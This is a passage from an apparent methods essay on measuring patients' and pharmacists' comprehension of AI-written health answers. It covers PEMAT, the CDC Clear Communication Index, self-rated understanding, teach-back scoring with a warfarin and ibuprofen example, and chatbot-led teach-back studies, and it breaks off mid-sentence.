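Raters can agree closely when they assess AI texts. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education*, two raters reached a kappa of 0.77 and disagreed about only one item, whether the text provided a summary. But small studies often cannot measure agreement precisely. In *How Successful Is AI in Developing Postsurgical Wound Care Education Material?*, ten experts gave an AI-written leaflet an average understandability score of 94%. Their agreement coefficient was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.95, so the true agreement could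 be poor or excellent.

### Whether PEMAT scores predict comprehension

PEMAT is unusual among checklists because its developers tested it on readers. From a set of 12 leaflets and videos, they gave each of 47 adults one about colonoscopy and one about asthma inhalers. An interviewer then asked comprehension questions while the adults could still look at the material.

People scored 76% on comprehension of the materials rated understandable on PEMAT and 75% on the others. The correlation between understandability scores and comprehension was 0.12. With 12 materials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.65, so the study can't rule out a useful relationship, but it provides no evidence of one.

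Actionability ratings matched readers' scores more closely. After seeing materials rated as actionable, people scored 76% on questions about what to do, compared with 63% for the other materials, and the correlation was 0.87. This may be because the actionability items are closer to what the questions tested, since readers are unlikely to know what to do if a leaflet doesn't mention any action.

The developers suggested that their readers were too capable to be hindered by poor understandability. All 47 had unlimited time and adequate health literacy on a short version of TOFHLA, although 14 had not finished high school. This explanation is plausible, but the same readers showed a difference for actionability under the same conditions, so the test could detect at least some differences.

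The developers also needed a cutoff between good and bad materials, and chose 70% without an empirical basis. AHRQ's scoring instructions don't set a pass mark. Yet *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* describes 70% or more as generally considered acceptable. *Comparative analysis of the effectiveness of microsoft copilot artificial intelligence chatbot* correctly reports that PEMAT has no set threshold. A score of 80% is not enough reason for a hospital to approve the ibuprofen answer, since nobody has shown that patients understand texts scoring above 70% better than texts scoring below it.

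### The CDC Clear Communication Index

Before scoring a text with the Clear Communication Index of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the rater has to write down who the primary audience is, what is known about their health literacy, what the text should achieve, and its main message. The score sheet from CDC (2014) has 20 yes-or-no items. Eleven apply to every text, and three each cover recommended behavior, numbers and risk. The score is again the percentage of possible points earned, but this index has an official pass mark of 90. CDC estimates in its user guide that scoring takes 15 minutes.

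For one item in the Index, raters judge whether the text uses words its primary audience uses, so "INR" can pass in an answer for pharmacists and fail in one for patients. This makes the Index better suited than PEMAT to measuring audience fit, provided the rater knows the audience.

A strict rater would give the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer 12 points out of 19, or 63%. It loses five points for having no visual emphasis, picture, list or headings, and for not explaining what experts know and don't know, which are odd things to expect of a 47-word text. CDC also has a 13-item version of the checklist for short messages such as Facebook posts, according to *A public health messaging tool* (2016), a summary by NCCMT, a Canadian public health center. This version drops all five of those items, and the answer scores 10 out of 12, or 83%.

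The two points the answer still loses are more useful. It recommends paracetamol without mentioning any risk, and it warns of bleeding without explaining where it might happen or how serious it could be, which a patient who thinks only of cuts and nosebleeds needs to know. The checklist catches this fault, which a readability formula would miss, and the writer can fix it before testing the answer on anyone.

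The evidence that the Index improves comprehension comes mainly from its developers. *The CDC Clear Communication Index Is an Evidence-Based Approach to Clarity*, by Baur and Prue, describes two online surveys CDC ran in which each person saw either an original CDC text or one revised with the Index. On average, 22% more people could state the main message after seeing a revised text. Of those who saw a revised text, 15% said it contained unfamiliar words, compared with 30% of those who saw an original.

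Stating the main message does test comprehension, but it is an easy task, and the Index specifically gives points for putting that message at the top. The surveys are evidence that revising a text with the Index helps. They did not test whether a text that scores 90 is easier to understand than a different text that scores 70, which someone grading chatbot answers needs to know.

NCCMT found no information on the Index's validity or reliability. More recently, in *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 raters score 30 texts with a Chinese version. The raters agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.62, but only after three weeks of training. The texts averaged 54 out of 100. The study found that experts considered the items relevant and that the items fit together statistically, but it did not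 test any readers' comprehension.

### How well readers judge their own understanding

Asking readers how well they understood a text avoids relying on experts to guess what others will find hard, but readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. Researchers then correlate each person's ratings with their scores. A 2020 meta-analysis by the psychologists Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer found an average correlation of about 0.24, and earlier reviews found about 0.27.

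The usual measure in this research is the gamma correlation. It is the share of text pairs that readers' ratings put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order, leaving out ties. A gamma of 0.24 means that readers correctly pick the text they understood better 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Averaging ratings over readers can make them much more useful. The people who tested PEMAT's materials also rated them from 1 to 10. Average ratings and average comprehension scores are available for 11 materials, and the correlation between them is 0.65. This is much stronger than the 0.12 for PEMAT's understandability scale or the −0.14 for school grade level. But with so few materials, the confidence interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.08 to 0.90.

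Averaging readers' ratings does not remove errors that the readers share. People seem to judge their understanding partly by how easy a text was to read, and simple texts are easy to read even when they leave out something important. This may be why ratings were similar in the trial by Guo and colleagues even though comprehension differed.

Simple texts can also make readers too sure of their own judgment. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues had laypeople read science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgment of them. The researchers call this the easiness effect. It is a problem because the popular articles leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the claims, and laypeople may underestimate how much they still depend on experts.

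A patient who has read the plain ibuprofen answer might therefore feel able to choose a cold remedy without asking a pharmacist. This confidence is useful only if he understood the answer, and a high clarity rating doesn't show whether he did.

### Ratings of simplified radiology reports

Research on AI-simplified radiology reports, which describe what a doctor saw on a scan, relies mostly on ratings. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 and found 38, covering 12,922 simplified reports. The evaluators were 387 laypeople, most of them patients, and 121 clinicians.

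Laypeople rated how well they understood the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 2.16 for the originals and 4.04 for the simplified versions. In the ten studies where people rated both, the difference was 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46). Alabed and colleagues describe the improvement as 87%, but the difference in points is the meaningful result because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.16 and 3.04, an improvement of 162%.

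Readability scores improved too. The Flesch–Kincaid grade of CT scan reports fell from 13.4 to 7.3. Clinicians gave the simplified reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but only 3.79 for having no potential to cause harm.

The pooled rate for errors of any kind was 7.2%. The raw rate was lower, at 4.5% (353 of 7,774 reports), probably because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports. Clinically significant errors affected 0.9% of reports in the two studies that measured them. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI models, often GPT-3.5, which clinicians rated as less accurate than GPT-4. Current models may therefore do better.

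None of these figures is a comprehension score. Alabed and colleagues pooled only self-reported understanding, and list the lack of objective testing as a limitation of the research. A gain of two points on a five-point scale is too large to dismiss, and the trials of discharge letters make it likely that patients understand simplified reports better. But the ratings can't show how much better, or whether patients misread the findings that matter most.

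In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) showed each of 100 adults in a German hospital only one version of a brain scan report, without mentioning AI. The simplified version averaged 4.00 for clarity and structure, compared with 2.17 for the original. The large gain among people who saw both versions is therefore unlikely to come mostly from exaggerating the contrast between them, though this study, too, had no comprehension test, and it used only one report.

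### A smaller gain with patient materials

Radiologists write their reports for other doctors, so it is not surprising that patients gave the originals low ratings. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, June 2026) instead tested simplified versions of material that manufacturers had provided for patients. Digital therapeutics are software programs that treat a medical condition, in this case insomnia or nicotine dependence. In each of two experiments, 500 Korean adults read either the manufacturer's explanation or GPT-4o's simplified version. They rated their understanding before and after reading, on a scale from 0 to 4.

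| Experiment | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia | Original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine | Simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Nicotine | Original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The simplified versions raised perceived understanding by 0.28 points more than the originals for insomnia and 0.22 more for nicotine dependence. These differences are statistically reliable but small, and even after reading the simplified text, the average person reported less than a moderate understanding. Ratings taken only after reading would not have shown how little people felt they had learned from the originals.

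The experiments cannot show that simpler language was responsible, because the simplified versions also had clearer paragraphs and emphasized key points, while the originals were plain text. Seo and colleagues also did not test readers' knowledge. Their five rating questions had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80, which means the answers were consistent with each other, but answers to questions about confidence can be consistent and still be a poor guide to comprehension.

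### Asking more useful questions

Ratings suit things that only the reader can report, such as whether an answer feels cold, whether they trust it, and whether they would finish it. The last matters because AI simplification often makes radiology reports longer. Ratings can also reveal a trade-off. In one study of 32 patients that Alabed and colleagues include, trust averaged 4.09 for simplified reports and 4.48 for the radiologists' own. Horr and colleagues, however, found that readers rated the simplified report higher for tone and trust, perhaps because they did not know AI was involved.

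Readers are also good at finding passages that confuse them. In Horr's study, people who read the original complained of too many medical expressions and asked for a glossary. A writer can act on such comments, but not on an average clarity score of 2.17. Specific questions produce more of this information:

| Common question | More informative version |
|---|---|
| Was the answer clear? | Underline anything you had to read twice or would need to look up. |
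| How well did you understand it? | You will now get five questions about it. How many will you get right? |
| Do you feel well informed? | How sure are you that you could pick a cold remedy that is safe with warfarin? |
| Do you trust this answer? | Would you act on it without asking a pharmacist? |
| Was it useful? | What did it tell you that you did not already know? |

Asking readers how many questions they expect to get right lets a tester compare their estimates with their actual scores. If patients expect to get 4.5 out of 5 and get 3, the AI's answer is making them overconfident. The question about the pharmacist can detect the easiness effect, especially if the tester also asks it about a more technical version of the answer. None of these ratings replaces a comprehension test, since a reader who has misunderstood "bleed" will not underline it.

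Keith Thiede and his colleagues found that people judged their understanding of texts much more accurately if, after a delay, they first wrote down a few keywords for each text from memory. This probably works because it makes people notice what they cannot remember. A tester can similarly give readers another task for a few minutes, then ask them to write down the answer's instructions from memory, and then have them rate how well they understood the answer.

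## Teach-back as a measure of understanding

Readers judge their own understanding better after trying to recall what a text told them. In teach-back, they recall it aloud to someone who knows the right answer. Doctors and nurses use the method to catch misunderstandings before a patient goes home. It can also measure how well patients understood an AI's answer, but only if the tester scores what they say before anyone corrects them.

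### The procedure

Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, describe a loop in which patients explain what they have just heard, the health worker clears up any misunderstandings, and the patient explains again. It has five steps:

1. Begin with a framing statement that puts the burden on the explainer.
2. Ask the patient, with an open question, to explain the information in their own words.
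3. Listen for each key message and note any that are missing or wrong.
4. Explain those points again in different words.
5. Ask again, and continue until the patient has every message right.

*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) suggests the framing statement "I want to make sure I explained correctly." Patients who hear this can expect a mistake to reflect on the explanation, so they have less reason to hide one.

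The request has to be open-ended because patients tend to say yes to "Do you understand?" even when they don't. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Teach-Back*, some wrongly think they understand and others are embarrassed to admit confusion. The physician Cliff Coleman offers better wordings, such as "How would you explain this to your partner?", in his lecture *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"* (2026). For a physical skill, such as using an inhaler, the health worker can ask for a demonstration.

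Coleman also presents a draft hospital policy that would require patients to explain their main problem, what to do about it and why that matters. The ibuprofen answer has similar key messages: what to avoid, why, and what to take instead.

### A misunderstanding and its repair

Suppose a man who takes warfarin has read the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer on his phone. A nurse asks him to put the phone away and says, "I want to check that this answer is clear enough. How would you explain to your wife what you can take for your back?" He replies, "I can't have ibuprofen, because it could make me bleed. So I'll take paracetamol, just enough to help. If that doesn't work, I've got some Nurofen in the cupboard." He has repeated the warning correctly, but he doesn't seem to know that Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen.

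A man who has been told not to take ibuprofen can repeat the rule, but he is about to take Nurofen because he doesn't know it is a brand of ibuprofen. If the nurse had asked whether he understood, he would have said yes.

The nurse says, "The answer should have mentioned that ibuprofen is sold under several names, including Nurofen, so Nurofen can make you bleed too. If you still need something after three days, a pharmacist can help." Then she asks what he will do if his back still hurts at the weekend. "Ask the pharmacist," he says, "and leave the Nurofen alone unless my doctor says it's all right." She then asks how he would choose tablets for a cold, a question he cannot answer by repeating what he has heard. He says he would check the box for ibuprofen.

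### Why final success is a poor score

The man ended the conversation with the right idea, which is the purpose of teach-back. But a tester who recorded only the end of the conversation would conclude that the AI's answer had worked, when it had failed and the nurse had corrected the misunderstanding.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can hide. Suppose that 60% of patients understand answer A at first and 90% understand answer B, and that each round of correction repairs 80% of the remaining misunderstandings. After two rounds, the shares who understand are

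A: 1 − 0.40 × 0.20² = 98.4%

B: 1 − 0.10 × 0.20² = 99.6%

A difference of 30 percentage points has shrunk to about one. With enough correction, almost any answer will appear to succeed.

The same thing happens in real studies. Talevski and colleagues include a study by Press and colleagues in which 42 hospital patients with lung disease were taught to use inhalers. After one round of teach-back, 86% used the inhaler correctly, and after a second round all of them did. This is good evidence that people can learn the technique, but neither figure shows how many would have used the inhaler correctly after the first explanation alone, because even the 86% was measured after a round of teaching.

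### Scoring the first attempt

To measure understanding with teach-back, the tester scores the patient's first explanation, before correcting anything. The tester may ask neutral questions such as "Is there anything else you would do?" but must not supply information. The tester corrects mistakes afterward, so that no patient leaves believing, for example, that Nurofen is safe with warfarin.

As in a comprehension test, two raters score the replies without knowing which version the patient read. For teach-back, they work from a transcript that stops at the first correction. They record whether each key message was right, incomplete, missing or wrong. "Missing" and "wrong" need separate codes because a patient who forgets to mention the pharmacist is in less danger than one who plans to take Nurofen. A scoring rule might mark the first message wrong if the patient rejects ibuprofen but accepts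 a product containing it.

The interviewer asks again by phone a few days later, when patients have had time to forget. The table shows invented results for 40 patients who read the ibuprofen answer. It counts only replies that both raters agreed were right.

| Key message | First attempt | After correction | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed | 26 (65%) | 40 (100%) | 33 (83%) |
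| The reason is bleeding | 34 (85%) | 40 (100%) | 36 (90%) |
| Paracetamol instead, low dose, ask if pain lasts | 22 (55%) | 39 (98%) | 27 (68%) |

Only the patients' first teach-back attempts test the AI's answer. The answer needs revision, because only 65% of the 40 patients understood its most important message on the first attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 50% to 78%, so the true figure is probably well below any sensible pass mark.

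The scores from three days later are harder to interpret because they also depend on the nurse's corrections. Even patients who needed no correction had practiced explaining the answer, which, according to AHRQ, helps people remember the information. To measure how much people remember from reading alone, a tester needs another group who read the answer and first explain it three days later. Recruiting people who don't take warfarin for this group would be safer, because nobody corrects their misunderstandings in the meantime.

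### What studies of teach-back have found

Most research on teach-back tests whether it helps patients, and reviews have reached different conclusions. Talevski and colleagues found it effective in 19 of 20 studies, but they rated only four of the 20 as high quality and seven as weak.

The 95% figure is also generous. The studies measured many things, including happiness, anxiety and readmission to hospital, and only six had comprehension or retained knowledge as a main outcome. One of the six reported that all 52 patients clearly understood how to take opioids, but it had no comparison group. The review's table also marks two results from an Australian telephone health service as improvements, although neither was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for both).

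*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 483 patients leaving the emergency department of a hospital in Delft, in the Netherlands. The first 239 received the usual explanation from a doctor. The next 244 also received teach-back from a nurse. A researcher then asked each patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should prompt them to return, and scored each reply from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension). The researcher asked again by phone two to four days later.

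| Patients with incomplete understanding | Usual explanation | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| At least one topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| At least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| When to come back, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| When to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. At discharge, the share of patients with a gap differed by 37 percentage points between the groups, but the teach-back patients had just rehearsed these topics with the nurse when the researcher asked about them. Within days, that share almost tripled in the teach-back group, and the difference between the groups fell to 19 points.

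The study was neither randomized nor blinded, so some of the difference may have other causes. More of the first group left during busy hours (68%, compared with 44% of the teach-back group), but this is unlikely to explain much, because time of discharge had no significant effect on scores in an analysis that adjusted for several differences between patients.

The 49% in the group without teach-back is the most useful figure for someone testing an explanation, because it shows how often the doctors' first explanation left a gap. But the researcher skipped any topic the doctor had not mentioned, so the figure is too favorable to the doctors. More than a third of patients, for example, heard nothing about when to come back. A tester of AI answers should ask about every key message, including any that the answer leaves out.

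The newest evidence is less encouraging. *Teach-Back in Clinical Communication* (Vick, Pace and colleagues, *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 2026) is a meta-analysis of randomized trials in adult patients and their caregivers. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) report in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* that it found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients did become more confident in managing their health and followed advice better, but the certainty of the evidence was low to very low.

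The meta-analysis does not show that teach-back fails to improve knowledge, because the evidence is of low certainty and better studies could easily change the result. Another 2026 review, *Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth*, found consistent improvements in knowledge across ten studies, but it included non-randomized and qualitative studies. Similarly, only nine of the 20 studies in the review by Talevski and colleagues were randomized trials. Weaker designs may account for some of the more favorable results.

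### Why the results conflict

Many trials cannot separate the effects of teach-back from those of the teaching that came with it. In one trial that Talevski and colleagues include, women with breast cancer attended 8 to 11 sessions of 1.5 to 2 hours each, or 12 to 22 hours of attention in total. They became much happier than women in the control group, but teach-back was only a small part of what they received.

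Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine trials involving parents and other caregivers of children. They found moderately certain evidence that programs including teach-back help people give children the right dose of medicine. But one of those programs also used plain language, pictures, a demonstration and a standard measuring tool, any of which could have helped.

The trials that come closest to isolating the effect of teach-back have less impressive results. Chen and colleagues showed 85 caregivers visual aids about how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and also used teach-back with about half of the caregivers. Teach-back did not significantly change how close caregivers came to the recommended amount, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. In a trial of 60 children with diabetes, teach-back raised self-care scores by about 25 points compared with routine education, but multimedia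 lessons raised them almost as much. Much of the benefit in such trials may come from extra teaching of any kind.

Seely and colleagues note that teach-back has no standard definition. Their version requires a framing statement, while Şenol and colleagues define teach-back by a repeated cycle of explaining and checking. A nurse who asks a patient to repeat the instructions once and then moves on might count as using teach-back in one trial but not in another.

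Even with a clear definition, staff may not use teach-back. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. If teach-back raised understanding by 20 percentage points and staff used it with 53% of patients, a trial would find a gain of only about 11 points.

Many studies of teach-back report too little to tell whether staff carried it out as intended. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that the main weakness was incomplete reporting of how staff prepared for and delivered teach-back, and whether they kept to the method. In interviews for *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* (2026), some health workers said that teach-back could feel unnatural and make them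 insecure, which affected whether they used it.

Results also depend on when people are tested. In a study of 171 people with diabetes by Kandula and colleagues, adding teach-back to an education program improved recall immediately afterward but not two weeks later. *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence and self-management*, a 2016 review by Ha Dinh and colleagues, found that patients knew more about their own diseases after teach-back, but found limited evidence that they retained this knowledge. A review that includes mostly immediate tests will therefore make teach-back look more effective than one with longer follow-up.

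Whether correcting patients helps them remember is a separate question from whether their first, uncorrected explanations show what they understood. Evidence about how much teach-back helps patients therefore neither validates nor undermines first-attempt scores. To validate the scores, researchers would have to compare them with the same patients' results on a comprehension test, or with what those patients later do at home.

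### How a first attempt can mislead

If an AI's answer says "Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin," a patient can repeat it word for word from memory with little understanding. AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings by Engaging Patients* stresses that teach-back means more than repeating what one has heard. Repeating the answer is especially easy while it is still on the screen. The tester can hide it, wait a few minutes, and ask the patient to explain the advice to a particular person or apply it to a new situation.

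Embarrassment can lower or distort the score. Coleman notes that people with low literacy often feel ashamed and hide their confusion. In a test, they may say very little, insist that everything was clear, or drop out. The framing statement should help, and the choice of interviewer may too. Mahajan and colleagues used nurses, expecting patients to find them more approachable than doctors. A tester should also report how many people declined to explain the answer, since leaving them out will probably make the answer look clearer than it is.

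Teach-back also requires patients to put their understanding into words. Someone who is shy, has had a stroke or is speaking a second language may know which tablets to avoid and still explain it badly. These patients can answer in their own language, or pick the safe products from a row of boxes. The Delft study excluded people who did not speak enough Dutch, so it provides little evidence on this problem. Coleman warns that a fluent talker, by contrast, can sound as if she understands when she does not.

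When a tester compares two versions of an answer, random assignment should spread readers who struggle to explain what they understand about evenly between the groups, and so favor neither version. These readers matter more when the tester uses a pass mark. If 85% of patients understand an answer but one in ten of those cannot explain it, only about 77% will pass, and a good answer could miss a target of 80%.

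Raters can also be too lenient. A nurse who hears "I'll be careful with painkillers" knows what the patient ought to mean and may give credit for details the patient left out. Averaging the scores can make the results look even better. In the Delft study, patients who received the usual explanation averaged 3.72 out of 4, yet almost half had a gap on at least one topic. Reporting each key message separately avoids this.

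### When a chatbot asks for the explanation

A chatbot could run the whole teach-back right after giving its answer. It would ask in the same way each time, give the patient as much time as they need, and save the first attempt automatically. A hospital could collect thousands of explanations from people who actually had the question, more than a team of nurses could collect. Some patients might also feel less embarrassed about making a mistake in front of a machine, though researchers would have to test that.

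Patients who type their explanations can copy the AI's answer or have another chatbot write the explanation, and slow typists may leave things out. Patients can speak instead, but transcription can introduce errors, and losing a single "not" would reverse the meaning of an explanation. A tester should therefore check a sample of transcripts against the recordings.

If a language model scores readers' explanations, high overall agreement with human raters can hide its most dangerous mistakes, which are passing explanations that are wrong. Suppose humans judge 30 of 200 explanations to be wrong, and the model passes 10 of those 30 and fails 2 of the 170 good ones. It agrees with the humans 94% of the time but misses a third of the misunderstandings. A validation should therefore report how many of the wrong explanations the model caught, separately for each key message.

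The model also needs a list of key messages that a competent person has checked. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin if taken with food, and then scores his explanation against that answer, it will mark "I shouldn't take ibuprofen" as a mistake and explain the advice again until he repeats it. Ordinary teach-back offers some protection because the nurse can notice that the advice is wrong.

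Two early systems show how chatbot-led teach-back might work. *PaniniQA* (2023) used GPT models to write questions about a patient's discharge instructions and respond to the patient's answers. The model received the original instructions and the conversation so far, but its output still contained factual errors. *EHRTutor* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asks its questions one at a time, teaches the patient through the conversation and finishes with a summary. Language models and medical experts clearly preferred it to a simpler system.

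Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer errors, but neither expert preference nor a simulated patient's performance when questioned after a conversation is evidence that real patients understood their instructions.

Studies with real patients have so far addressed other questions. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 urology patients asked a GPT-4 chatbot about their condition in 2024. Most found its replies understandable, but they rated human urologists higher on this. These ratings measure perceived understanding rather than tested comprehension.

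Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, randomly assigned patients to a chatbot or to traditional education. This design tests whether the chatbot as a whole helps, so it cannot isolate the effect of asking patients to explain what they learned. A brief search found no study of chatbot-led teach-back with real patients, though one may exist. Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026), in *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, favor the idea but rely on indirect evidence from outside dentistry. They also note that the dental studies of teach-back they reviewed lacked a validated way to score comprehension.

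In a fairly simple direct test, researchers would give patients the same AI answer and randomly assign a nurse or a chatbot to ask for their first explanation of it. Two people and a language model would score every transcript, and the patients would then take the same comprehension test. The results would show whether patients explain themselves as fully to a chatbot as to a nurse, and whether the model's scores predict comprehension as well as the human scores do. A nurse would have to be available throughout, in case the chatbot failed to correct a patient who still planned to take the Nurofen.

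## Testing answers meant for experts

Health researchers developed comprehension tests, readability formulas, checklists and teach-back mainly to catch text that is too hard for its readers. Answers for specialists such as pharmacists more often fail even though the reader can understand every word, because they leave out a detail she needs, drop a qualification that would change her decision, or use half their length on things she learned as a student.

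### Why the usual scores say little

A low reading grade level doesn't make an answer better for a pharmacist, who reads "INR" faster than an explanation of the blood test. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to how much a user knows, describes experts as expecting dense, terse answers that put the conclusion first, use jargon without explaining it and omit the basics. This description comes from a general theory of how people acquire skills, so testers should still check it with the specialists the answers are written for.

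A different problem with comprehension questions is that experts get nearly all of them right. Suppose 95% of pharmacists already know that ibuprofen and warfarin together cause bleeding. Even a perfect answer could raise that figure by only 5 percentage points, and a trial would need nearly 1,200 pharmacists to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 98%.

Answers that are too simple can also do harm, because knowledgeable readers stop reading them carefully. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), August, Lo and colleagues ran three experiments with about 200 people each. Each participant read summaries of three research papers, each at a different level of complexity. Experts wrote the summaries for the first experiment, and language models wrote them for the other two. People who knew little about the topic generally had the best reading experience with the plainest summaries. People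 who knew the topic well got no such benefit and were more likely to skip sections of the plain summaries. Readers most often skipped the section on the paper's limitations.

Skipping that part is a problem because knowing a topic well does not tell you the limitations of a study you haven't read. Ratings would not have revealed the skipping, since these readers found the plain summaries as engaging as the complex ones. Missing content does not fully explain it, because knowledgeable readers still skipped more in the third experiment, where the summaries were meant to explain details instead of removing them. However, the participants were members of the public, and pharmacists reading about a drug may be more careful.

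An AI system may also leave out facts when a user claims to be an expert. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) sent six models questions about quitting smoking from 12 invented users, including a retired pharmacist. They counted how many of seven basic topics, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms, each reply mentioned. Five of the six models mentioned fewer topics to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from 4.17 topics for novices to 2.74 for experts, while GPT-5.5 mentioned slightly more topics to experts.

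The counts came from matching phrases, and the invented experts also differed from the novices in smoking history, so claimed expertise may not be the only cause of the lower counts. It is also unclear whether the lower counts are a fault, since a retired pharmacist who says he is very familiar with nicotine replacement doesn't need to be told that it exists. To tell whether an omitted fact was one the reader needed, a tester has to find out what real pharmacists know and what they do after reading the answer.

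### What a text can leave unsaid

Walter Kintsch, who distinguished the textbase from the situation model, also helped test whether spelling everything out helps all readers. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) first gave junior high school students one of three versions of a biology text. The students did better with versions that had a clearer overall structure and more explanation.

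In the second experiment, each student read one of four versions of a text. The researchers separately varied how clearly neighboring sentences connected and how clearly the parts connected to the overall topic. Writers can connect sentences by replacing pronouns with nouns and linking new concepts to familiar ones, according to Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*. Headings help connect the parts to the topic.

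Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the fully connected text. Students who knew more did better with the least connected one, but only on tasks that needed a situation model, such as drawing inferences, solving problems and sorting keywords. Everyone did better on simple recall with the connected text, according to Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022). McNamara and colleagues argue that readers without background knowledge can't fill the gaps in a less connected text, while knowledgeable readers have to work out the missing links from what they already know, which gives them a deeper understanding.

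Later evidence is mixed. Long and colleagues note that the deeper tasks in this research have produced three patterns. The least connected text sometimes helped knowledgeable readers and hurt the others, sometimes helped knowledgeable readers without affecting the others, and sometimes made no difference to anyone. Preliminary analyses in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, showed no overall effect of how connected the text was. This does not refute the original finding, because more connected text could have helped novices and hurt knowledgeable readers equally. But it is a reason not to count on the effect in a new group of readers.

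The experiments were also about learning. A student preparing for an exam may benefit from extra mental work, but a pharmacist with a customer waiting probably won't. A writer can safely leave out only what the pharmacist can reliably work out herself. She can do without the "since" in the sentence about the INR, but she needs "roughly doubles" because she can't work out the size of the risk from general knowledge.

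### The expertise reversal effect

Research on teaching has found a broader version of the same pattern, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. As Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, support that keeps beginners from overloading their working memory can stop helping people who know more, and may even hold them back.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 experiments with 5,924 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that learners with little prior knowledge scored 0.505 standard deviations higher with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge scored 0.428 standard deviations higher with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support would outscore about 69% of beginners with less, and the average knowledgeable learner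 with less support would outscore about 67% of knowledgeable learners with more.

According to The eLearning Coach, the meta-analysis also found that helping novices matters more than withholding help from experts. So if one answer has to serve both, it is probably safer to explain too much than too little.

The "experts" in this research are usually students who know more about a particular task, which limits how well the findings apply to professionals with years of experience. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), for example, 93 students learned about statistics, and some became "experts" by reading an introduction with added examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they had to remember it.

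The effect also varies with age and subject. It was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The effect is a good reason to test whether an answer explains too much, but a writer can't use it to work out how much explanation a pharmacist wants.

### ELI-Why

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write for readers at different levels. They collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as "Why is the sky blue?", and had GPT-4 answer them for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The prompt for the graduate version described a reader with a PhD in the subject who wanted to check important information and might teach it.

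In the first experiment, people acting as teachers read explanations for 400 questions and judged which level each explanation suited. Three people judged each one, and the majority judgment was used. GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most of the explanations seemed to suit high school readers, whatever the intended level.

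For 40 of the questions, the researchers also picked explanations from web sources such as academic journals and, for simple explanations, a Reddit forum. These matched the intended level 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the human choices, because two researchers searched separately and then agreed on the best explanation, while GPT-4 got one attempt. The judges were required to have only a high school education, so although they could recognize academic prose, they often couldn't tell whether a physicist would find it useful.

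Reading-ease scores for the three levels overlapped. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary readers, 45.5 for high school readers and 34.7 for graduates. The standard deviation within each level was about 14.5. If the scores follow bell curves, an elementary explanation of one question has about an 18% chance of scoring as harder than a graduate explanation of another. GPT-4 also wrote more for graduates, averaging 8.5 sentences versus 4.6 for elementary readers, although a specialist may want a shorter explanation.

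In the second experiment, adults judged explanations for themselves by answering two questions:

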